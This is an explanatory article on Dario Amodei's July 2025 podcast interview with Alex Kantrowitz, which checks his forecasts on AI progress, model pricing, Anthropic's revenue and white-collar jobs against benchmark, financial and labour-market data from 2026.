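# Dario Amodei's July 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, and how its forecasts have fared

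## What Amodei said in July 2025

On 30 July 2025 the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz released an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The episode, Big Technology Podcast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), runs for an hour and ten minutes. Amodei argued that AI was still improving exponentially and put the chance that it would stop improving within two years at 20 to 25%. He also objected angrily to being called a "doomer", a usually hostile word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, or who wants to slow it down for that reason. Most of his dated forecasts come due around the middle of 2027.

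Amodei, born in San Francisco in 1983, studied physics before moving to biology as a graduate student at Princeton. He entered AI in 2014, when he joined a research team at the Chinese search company Baidu. After ten months at Google, he joined OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, in 2016. There he led the work on GPT-3, an early large language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code). He left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Kantrowitz, Big Technology, 2025). At the time of the interview, investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion, and most of its revenue came from companies that paid to use its models in their own products. Kantrowitz therefore thought Anthropic would be "a barometer of AI's progress".

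Kantrowitz founded Big Technology and appears on the business channel CNBC. He was previously a senior technology reporter at BuzzFeed News, according to Reworked's *Alex Kantrowitz*. He recorded the conversation at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for the profile, which draws on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and with friends, colleagues and competitors. The fullest text is a transcript by an outside website, The Singju Post (2025), but it contains errors. In the opening question, for instance, Kantrowitz appears to tell Amodei "You said I could wipe out half" of a class of jobs, where he clearly means "AI" rather than "I". The profile prints many of the same remarks more cleanly. It omits the 20 to 25% figure, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* also reports it.

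The opening question was essentially what had got into him. Amodei had spent the spring and early summer in public disputes. In May he warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. He wanted tighter controls on the export of AI chips to China, which put him at odds with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. In June he wrote in the New York Times against a Republican proposal to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that he found the motive understandable, since a patchwork of state laws could burden companies, but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that AI was advancing too fast for such a ban, and wrote in a line Quartz quoted that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years". By the time of the interview,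 the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, as Amodei (2025) recalled that October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*.

Amodei told Kantrowitz that he had been describing the same trend for years, and that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as the systems grew more powerful. His view of how AI improves is therefore central to the interview.

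### Scaling laws and the two stages of training

Amodei bases his confidence on the scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. Kantrowitz describes them as "really more of an observation" than laws. At Baidu, Amodei and his colleagues saw speech recognition improve smoothly as they enlarged their models. The same thing happened with text at OpenAI. GPT-2 was in effect a larger version of the first GPT, and it worked much better.

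Amodei's January 2025 essay about a Chinese competitor, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, illustrated the regularity with made-up numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Because each equal gain in performance requires ten times the spending, steady progress needs steeply rising investment. Progress could end because the regularity breaks down or because chips, money or data run short. Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of reaching a given level of performance about fourfold a year, and he observed that companies put the savings into training stronger models.

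Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, most of it from the internet. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems, often writing out its reasoning, and the training process reinforces whatever led to good answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In the January essay, Amodei wrote that companies had barely begun to spend on reinforcement learning, so raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was still enough for "huge gains". In July, he told Kantrowitz that the two stages were now "scaling up together", at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that he saw nothing to prevent further scaling. He conceded that models had advanced less on subjective tasks than on mathematics and code, but called this "very much a temporary obstacle".

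### A timeline without "AGI"

Kantrowitz told Amodei that nearly everyone he had interviewed thought Amodei had about the shortest timeline of any head of a major AI laboratory. He asked why it was so short and why anyone should believe it. Amodei replied that it depended on what one meant by a timeline, and he rejected the two terms people usually use to state one, AGI and superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, and superintelligence means AI well beyond any person. Amodei called both terms "totally meaningless". He said they sounded like marketing, "something designed to activate people's dopamine", and that he never used them in public.

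Amodei had made a milder version of this complaint in October 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what AI might do for the world, he called AGI an imprecise term laden with hype and science fiction, and proposed "powerful AI" instead. He defined this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Parts of this definition are debatable, but it is specific enough that an observer could recognise such a system when it arrived.

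In the interview Amodei described "the exponential", his name for the way AI capability and the revenue it earns multiply steadily over equal periods. He said that every few months there is a model better than the one before. Observers can check whether this continues, but they cannot tell from the rate of improvement alone when models will be good enough to do a scientist's or an accountant's job. Amodei did not use the definition in the interview, and he gave no date for the short timeline that Kantrowitz asked about.

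For a date, readers have to look at what Amodei wrote at other times, and that date moves. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it might take much longer. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A year later Fortune (2026) reported on a new essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he argued that powerful AI might arrive as soon as the next one to two years, a window that runs to January 2028. The earliest arrival was then about as far off as it had been fifteen months before. This is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because "as early as" gives only the earliest date in a range, and that date can slip without the forecast being wrong. But it does make the forecast hard to pin down. In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology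 had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", a margin as long as the one or two years his forecast covers.

### Predicting the technology and predicting its uptake

When Kantrowitz suggested that a belief in imminent change lay behind Amodei's warnings, Amodei answered that the future was very hard to predict, "particularly on the societal side". He found it hard to say when companies would deploy AI, how much they would spend on it, or when it would produce medical cures. He called the underlying technology "more predictable, but still uncertain", and had grown more confident about it.

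*Machines of Loving Grace* argues that factors other than intelligence limit what an AI system can achieve. Experiments on cells and animals can't be rushed, data may not exist, and people keep their habits and their laws. The essay cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that worked but had far less effect than they might have had, because of regulation or misplaced fear. With Kantrowitz, Amodei used the example of the internet in the 1990s. He said faster networks and computers made a global communications system possible within a few years, and almost nobody foresaw how quickly it would come, but an economic crash or the loss of some satellites could have delayed it.

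Economists call this uptake diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by firms and people, as distinct from what it can do. Amodei's distinction is sensible, but it weakens some of his own remarks. He gave spending by companies as an example of what is hard to foresee, yet a little later in the conversation he cited Anthropic's revenue, which consists of such spending, as a sign of the exponential. His statements about revenue, the size of the AI industry and jobs all depend on diffusion, so by his own account they deserve less confidence than what he said about the models.

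### The claims and when they fall due

The table lists the claims from the interview that can be checked against later events, along with the jobs forecast Amodei made two months earlier. "Continual learning" is a model's ability to keep learning from experience after its training ends. "Alignment" means getting a model to act in line with human intentions.

| Claim | Kind | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
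| Models stop getting better at some point in the next two years (the stall) | Probability: 20 to 25% | End of July 2027 |
| The most advanced models cost about as much as in July 2025, to within an order of magnitude, and work far more autonomously | Expectation ("my guess") | July 2027 |
| Anthropic's revenue is "well into the hundred billions" of dollars if its growth continues for two years | Hypothetical | July 2027 |
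| AI is the biggest industry in the world "in a couple years" | Expectation, prefaced by "if I'm right" | About mid-2027 |
| Progress on subjective tasks catches up with mathematics and code | Expectation | No date |
| Continual learning proves easier than it seems and yields mostly to scale | Tentative expectation | No date |
| Businesses use AI more than consumers do | Expectation | No date |
| Amodei calls for slowing down "a lot" if models get a few years ahead and alignment techniques stay as they were | Conditional promise | Whenever the condition holds |
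| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% | Warning of a possibility, made to Axios in May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 |

The stall is the only entry with a stated probability, and a single outcome cannot show whether that probability was right. If models keep improving until August 2027, that will be consistent with Amodei's forecast, but also with a forecast of a 5% chance of a stall. He named possible causes, including a shortage of data or computing power, but no measure for telling whether models had stopped improving. He said that if a stall happened, his warnings would look "totally silly" and he would be fine with people making fun of him.

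Amodei expected the price of any given level of ability to fall. He thought the price of the best available model might go up or down but would probably stay within "the same order of magnitude". That leaves room for a price several times higher or lower, so only a dramatic change would count against this second forecast.

The revenue figure is the easiest to misquote. Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was then about $4.5 billion, and Amodei asked his listener to suppose that the growth of the preceding years continued for two more, which would take it to hundreds of billions. He then said "I'm not saying that'll happen". If Anthropic falls short, he will not have made a false prediction, but his argument that people underrate exponentials will have lost its most striking example. His remark about the world's biggest industry is closer to a real forecast.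 In that remark, "if I'm right" refers to his general view that the AI business is growing exponentially, so a miss would count against that view.

Amodei promised to advocate slowing down if models became much stronger without better means of controlling them. He did not say that Anthropic would stop on its own. He was "pretty bearish" on Meta's attempt to hire away AI researchers with enormous pay offers, and he considered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a "red herring" in judging competition, but he attached no date to either view.

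The interview contains no new forecast about jobs. In his first question, Kantrowitz cites Amodei's recent forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei replies that he has a duty to warn the world, but neither repeats nor withdraws the figure. Much later he mentions Anthropic's economic index, which tracks how people use its models at work, as evidence that the company tries to back up what it says about the economy. The forecast therefore still dates from May 2025, and its original wording stands. Two days after the interview came out, Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, wrote that Amodei had predicted AI "would wipe out half of all white-collar jobs", which presents a possibility as a certainty and extends it beyond entry-level jobs.

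## Model progress and Anthropic's revenue

Amodei's forecasts about models and revenue rest on the same arithmetic. He told Kantrowitz that if something doubles every six months, then two years before it arrives it looks only one-sixteenth of the way there, because two years hold four doublings. An observer who saw it grow from one thirty-second to one-sixteenth in half a year, and expected it to keep adding the same amount every half-year, would put the end 15 years away instead of two.

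The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the doubling will continue, and growth that will level off can look the same early on as growth that won't. "One-sixteenth of the way" has a clear meaning for revenue, which is measured in dollars, but intelligence has no such unit and no agreed endpoint. Amodei's example also grows more slowly than the revenue he went on to describe. Tenfold growth a year means doubling roughly every 3.6 months, so two years before the end, revenue would be one-hundredth of its final level.

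### Diminishing returns

Kantrowitz objected that many in the industry were talking about diminishing returns from scaling. Amodei replied that Anthropic saw none, and gave coding as his example. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that each of the last four or five Claude models had been substantially better at coding than the one before. He also cited SWE-bench, which gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and checks its fixes with the project's own tests. The best score had risen from about 3% to between 72% and 80% in 18 months, depending on how it was measured.

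That is fast progress per month. People who complain of diminishing returns usually mean progress per unit of computing power, which can easily slow even while monthly progress stays fast. In the made-up figures from Amodei's January 2025 essay, moving from a $1 million model to a $10 million one gains 20 percentage points, at a cost of $450,000 per point. The next tenfold increase in spending also gains 20 points, but at $4.5 million per point. A company that multiplies its spending by ten every year will therefore still gain 20 points every year. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks follow the same pattern, rising with the logarithm of how long the model trains.

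So Amodei and the people he was answering could both be right, but the steady yearly gains he described will last only while spending keeps multiplying or better methods make up for slower growth in spending.

SWE-bench can't show whether progress has stalled. From 80%, a score can rise by at most 20 points, so it will flatten near the top even if models keep improving. Testing the forecast requires measures on which scores have more room to rise.

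### Progress since July 2025

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Epoch AI (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* that October, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The top score thus rose about sixteenfold in little more than half the time Amodei's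 example allows for such a rise, though this measure also has a ceiling, so it can't double twice more. The same announcement reports that the model wrote out a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

Models have clearly kept improving, but they still can't be relied on to do an employee's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation sets for its staff. This doesn't count against Amodei's forecast, which was about whether models improve, but it is a reason not to read an index score as a measure of how much of a job a model can do.

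Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main rivals, gave a more sober account in October 2026. It found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. The steady rise shows that progress had not stalled, and the scaling argument predicts gains from more computing power. The report does count against the stronger claim that AI is already making AI research much faster. That may be changing. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International (2026) reported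 in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, roughly a doubling in the pace of progress, but no current model has crossed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*.

By early December 2026, 16 of the 24 months in Amodei's forecast had passed without a stall. If the risk were spread evenly over the two years, his 20 to 25% chance of a stall would leave about 7 to 9% for the remaining eight months. The recent above-trend scores are a reason to put it lower.

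### Scoring the stall forecast

Forecasters often score a probability by its squared error, known as the Brier score. They write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then square the difference. Lower scores are better. The table compares Amodei's range with a more confident forecaster and one who tosses a coin.

| Stated chance of a stall | Score if no stall by the end of July 2027 | Score if models stall |
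|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 20% (Amodei's lower figure) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 25% (Amodei's upper figure) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If there is no stall, the person who said 5% will score better than Amodei, but that would be weak evidence that 5% was the better estimate. Two years without a stall had a 95% chance if the 5% forecast was right and a 75 to 80% chance if Amodei's was, so that outcome would favour the 5% forecast by only about 1.2 or 1.3 to 1. Checking a forecaster who says 20 to 25% would require collecting about a hundred such forecasts and seeing whether 20 to 25 of the events happen, but Amodei made only one.

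A stall would be more informative, because it would count against the confident forecaster far more than against Amodei. It would also be hard to date, because if models stopped improving in June 2027, nobody could distinguish that from an ordinary gap between releases until some months later.

### Continual learning

Kantrowitz also asked Amodei about an objection from Patel, who had called the lack of continual learning "a huge, huge problem". A model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but it does not improve after its training ends. A new employee who starts out worse learns the job and overtakes the model.

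Amodei first replied that AI could transform the economy even if nobody ever solved this problem. He asked Kantrowitz to imagine a Nobel Prize winner in biology who can't read new textbooks or absorb new information. He argued that 10 million such people would still make many breakthroughs, despite the serious handicap. The argument is reasonable for research that divides into separate problems, but weaker for ordinary office work, where much of an employee's value comes from knowing a particular firm and its customers.

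His second reply was that greater scale and "a slightly different way of thinking about things" would probably solve the problem. Models already learn within a conversation, since they can use whatever is in their context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Amodei saw no reason in principle why that window couldn't hold 100 million words, about what a person hears in a lifetime. Training could also adjust the model itself, with one loop of learning inside each task and another across many tasks. As a precedent, he cited reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but was overcome with reinforcement learning once models could write down their working. That is encouraging, but it is a single precedent from tasks with checkable answers, so we can't tell from it how many other obstacles will be overcome the same way.

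Sceptics raised a related objection in autumn 2025. One of them was Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, whom Patel interviewed that September. As Patel later paraphrased it to Amodei, a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. Rising scores don't refute this objection, because it concerns how models acquire their skills.

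Amodei accepted that there was "a genuine puzzle here", because models train on trillions of words or word fragments, far more than any person encounters, but he guessed that it didn't matter. He placed training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, since a model, unlike a baby's brain, starts as random numbers. Patel asked why companies build practice environments for particular office programs if models can pick things up as they go. Amodei answered that the aim was to cover a broad range of tasks. The first GPT, trained on a narrow collection of literary text, generalised badly, while GPT-2, trained on a wide sweep of the internet, began to generalise well. He expected the same from reinforcement learning as its tasks became more varied.

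In that conversation he spoke of context windows of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 750,000 words. That is less than 1% of the lifetime's worth of words he had imagined in July. Models in 2026 can therefore learn a lot during a task, but they lose what they learned when the task ends unless someone stores it. Amodei's first reply has held up better than his second, because models have improved enormously without a general solution and the solution he expected has yet to appear.

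Amodei had also become more guarded about subjective tasks, which in July he had called a temporary obstacle. He told Patel that his one "little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was still almost certain that there was a way for AI to do such work, and gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would be equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center". He also said that "we are near the end of the exponential", by which he meant that models were close to that level, not that progress was about to stall.

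### The price of the best models

Amodei guessed that in two years the best models would cost about what they did in July 2025, to within an order of magnitude. Anthropic's most capable model then, Claude Opus 4, had a list price of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Anthropic's best model now, Fable 5.2, costs $8 and $40. The price has fallen by a little under half, well within the range he gave. An optional fast mode costs $16 and $80, almost exactly the old price. He also forecast that any given level of ability would get cheaper, and it has, since a much stronger model now costs less than Opus 4 did.

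A customer's bill can rise even as the list price per token falls, because a model that reasons at length or works alone for hours uses far more tokens than one that answers a question. Developers were already complaining about this in July 2025, when Kantrowitz told Amodei that newer Claude models were costing some of them more than ever.

### Testing the revenue hypothetical

Amodei's hypothetical starts from annualised revenue of $4.5 billion at the end of July 2025. Tenfold yearly growth would take that to about $97 billion by the end of November 2026 and $450 billion by the end of July 2027. The table compares this hypothetical growth with the figures available so far. The December to May figures come from company announcements that Willison (2026) collected, the July 2026 figure from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and the last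 two from Nolan.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Tenfold growth from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | about $9 billion | $12 billion |
| Early April 2026 | over $30 billion | $22 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | $28 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion (reported) | $45 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion | $66 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | $80 billion |

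Fifteen months later, revenue was almost exactly on the hypothetical's course. It would have reached $72 billion by July 2027 at the slower pace in Amodei's example, doubling every six months, and Anthropic passed that figure in October 2026. Early in 2026, Amodei told Patel that the growth "can't go on forever" and would probably slow somewhat that year.

Growth did slow, but only after a spring in which revenue ran far ahead of the tenfold path, and by October that lead was gone. To reach $450 billion by the end of July 2027, growth would have to speed up again, from 14% in October to 21% a month. Sustained growth of 14% a month would lead to about $265 billion, and the average pace from July to October would lead to about $160 billion, so a figure in the low hundreds of billions is plausible.

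All these figures are annualised, so for a growing company they are well above the revenue actually recorded. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, so one strong month raises the whole figure. The total can also include money from customers Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules.

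The recorded revenue figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. The $16.3 billion in many headlines covers six months of past sales, from January to June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), while the $97 billion above is a full year of sales at the latest pace. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gives earlier totals of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025. By this stricter measure, revenue also grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. Anthropic took in another $17 billion from July to September 2026, so it needs about $13 billion in the last quarter, less than in the previous one, for a further tenfold year.

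The slowdown is clearer in the quarterly figures. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, below the 78% a quarter needed for tenfold yearly growth. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and expected growth to pick up again. If that is right, the slowdown is weak evidence about AI as a whole. Anthropic's revenue depends on its position against competitors as well as on the technology, so it is a less direct sign of "the exponential" than Amodei made it sound. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

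### Profits, model by model

Kantrowitz mentioned that Anthropic was expected to lose about $3 billion in 2025. Amodei answered with a thought experiment, and stressed that the numbers were not Anthropic's. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023. In 2024 that model brings in $200 million, but the company spends $1 billion training the next one. In 2025 the second model brings in $2 billion, and the company spends $10 billion on a third. The accounts show a loss of $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, even though each model that has gone on sale has brought in twice its training cost.

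The reasoning works as long as the next model pays off too. If models stop improving, the company may never recover the $10 billion, and Amodei conceded that the last round of spending could turn out to be a "boondoggle". He thought the company would still have a viable business selling its existing models. Kantrowitz pointed out that if Anthropic stopped investing, free open-weight models might catch up and take its customers.

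Anthropic's real accounts look worse than the example by one measure and better by others. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. But $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's shares did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, as Nolan reported.

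In Amodei's example, spending on the next model always exceeds revenue from the last. Anthropic's revenue caught up with its spending in early 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter but lost $567 million in the next, a loss it attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts.

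Much of Anthropic's risk now comes from its spending commitments. Nolan reported that these total about $895 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure. Tully counts $630 billion in infrastructure contracts alone and says Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that. If models stopped improving, the company would owe far more than the cost of one wasted training run.

### The biggest industry in the world

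Amodei also said that, if he was right, AI would be the biggest industry in the world "in a couple years". It is still far from that size. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion in August 2026, according to Axios, which cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic may not measure revenue the same way. Adding Anthropic's $81 billion gives roughly $120 billion. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter, a pace of $184 billion a year. The world uses about 100 million barrels of oil a day, which at $60 a barrel comes to some $2.2 trillion a year, about 18 times the two AI companies' combined revenue. Even if both companies' revenue now grew at a rate of tenfold a year, the total would reach only about $680 billion by the end of July 2027, two years after the interview.

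A broader definition of the industry, including chips, data centres and the AI products of Google, Microsoft and others, would narrow the gap. But much of that money is one AI business paying another, so adding it up counts the same dollars more than once. Amodei didn't define the industry. If it means what customers pay for AI itself, his claim will almost certainly fail by mid-2027, even though Anthropic's own growth has so far kept up with his most extreme illustration.

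## The spread of AI and white-collar jobs

Anthropic's revenue shows that companies are buying AI, but not what they then do with their staff. Kantrowitz's first question was about this, and he cited a forecast from Axios. After interviewing Amodei, Axios reported on 28 May 2025 that within one to five years AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20%. Counting from that date, the forecast period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030.

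The wording is Axios' paraphrase. "Could" doesn't specify a probability, so nobody can score this forecast as they can the 20 to 25% chance of a stall. In the closest direct quotation, Amodei imagines a cure for cancer, an economy growing at 10% a year, and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios called this "one very possible scenario" in his mind. He presumably meant unemployment, because about 41% of Americans aged 16 and over already have no job, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The unemployment rate excludes most of them because they aren't looking for work.

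The forecast loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs is hard to reconcile with 20% unemployment, the top of the range. Raising unemployment from today's 4% to 10% would take about 10 million more unemployed people. If they all came from the lost half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and none found other work, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs today. That is possible, since Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts 62% of American workers, or roughly 100 million people, in knowledge work. Reaching 20% the same way would take about 54 million entry-level jobs, more than half of all knowledge work. The 20% figure therefore makes sense only if AI also displaces many experienced workers, or if the losses set off a recession.

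Axios also described how the losses would happen. Companies would stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace existing staff with agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole pieces of work by themselves. The first two steps involve no layoffs, so people looking for a first job would feel them before anyone else. In May 2025 people mainly used AI models to help them with their work. Amodei said that companies would shift towards having AI do the work itself in "as little as a couple of years or less", or by about May 2027.

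### Firms' use of AI

Amodei said in the interview that AI uptake was hard to predict. The best regular measure of it in the United States is a Census Bureau survey sent to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms in September 2023 said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%, so the older and newer numbers aren't directly comparable. On the newer question, use rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in the survey ending on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

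The figure of a quarter of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when larger employers count for more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated from the Bureau's data that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October. AI use is also higher in white-collar industries. In May the rate was 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance, against about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

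Using AI once in two weeks is a low bar, though. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only an hour and a half a week with it.

There is little sign yet of the shift from assistance to automation. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) interpreted Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report, which drew on 2 million conversations with Claude, as showing that AI was changing how people work rather than whether they work. Two-thirds of the American firms using AI mainly used it to assist with tasks, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, a summary of the Census paper. These figures date from last winter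 or earlier, before the strongest current agents existed, and Amodei's deadline is still some months away.

Few firms report that AI has affected their headcount. When the Census Bureau asked last winter how AI had affected total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% of businesses reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on jobs or productivity over three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, which is far too small a cut to halve any large group of jobs.

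Software shows why heavy use of AI can change so little. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step in making a product, and progress is limited by the time people take to decide what to build, check it and release it. Results from the Remote Labor Index, which scores finished projects, suggest that models are also getting better at whole projects, but a firm has to reorganise its work before it needs fewer employees as a result.

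### Unemployment and hiring

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, so it has moved away from Amodei's range since the window opened. But the rate fell even though the number of people in work dropped by about 120,000, because the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) shrank by about a million. If that million had kept looking for work without finding it, the rate would have been about 4.6%. People leave the labour force for many reasons, including retirement, so this doesn't show that AI caused them to leave.

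Payrolls were flat in November, losing 6,000 jobs after gaining an average of 67,000 a month over the preceding year. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the economy was at or near full employment and running out of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw a "low hire, low fire" market. If Long is right, people with jobs are keeping them while newcomers struggle to find work, which would hurt young people even if AI played no part.

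Unemployment among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree fell from 2.9% to 2.4% over the year, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of white-collar work. But that figure leaves out most recent graduates, because they are under 25.

Junior hiring can fall with little change in the overall unemployment rate. Suppose that two million young people worked in the occupations where AI can do the most, and that a fifth of those jobs disappeared. Even if all 400,000 counted as unemployed, the national rate would rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The real effect would be smaller still, because a graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed and one who goes back to university is usually excluded from the rate. Detecting such a change requires data on young workers by occupation.

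### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million Americans. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

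Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy.

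The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. That fits the first step in Axios' sequence. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also uses Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers lost ground in the first group, while employment was flat or rising in the second. The paper suggests that AI handles knowledge from textbooks and written procedures well, and that this is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced staff also know things they learned on the job, which a model has more trouble reproducing.

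Fortune (2026) reported that critics pushed back as soon as the first version of the paper came out in August 2025. The obvious alternative explanation is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. According to the paper, the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it kept widening well after interest rates had peaked.

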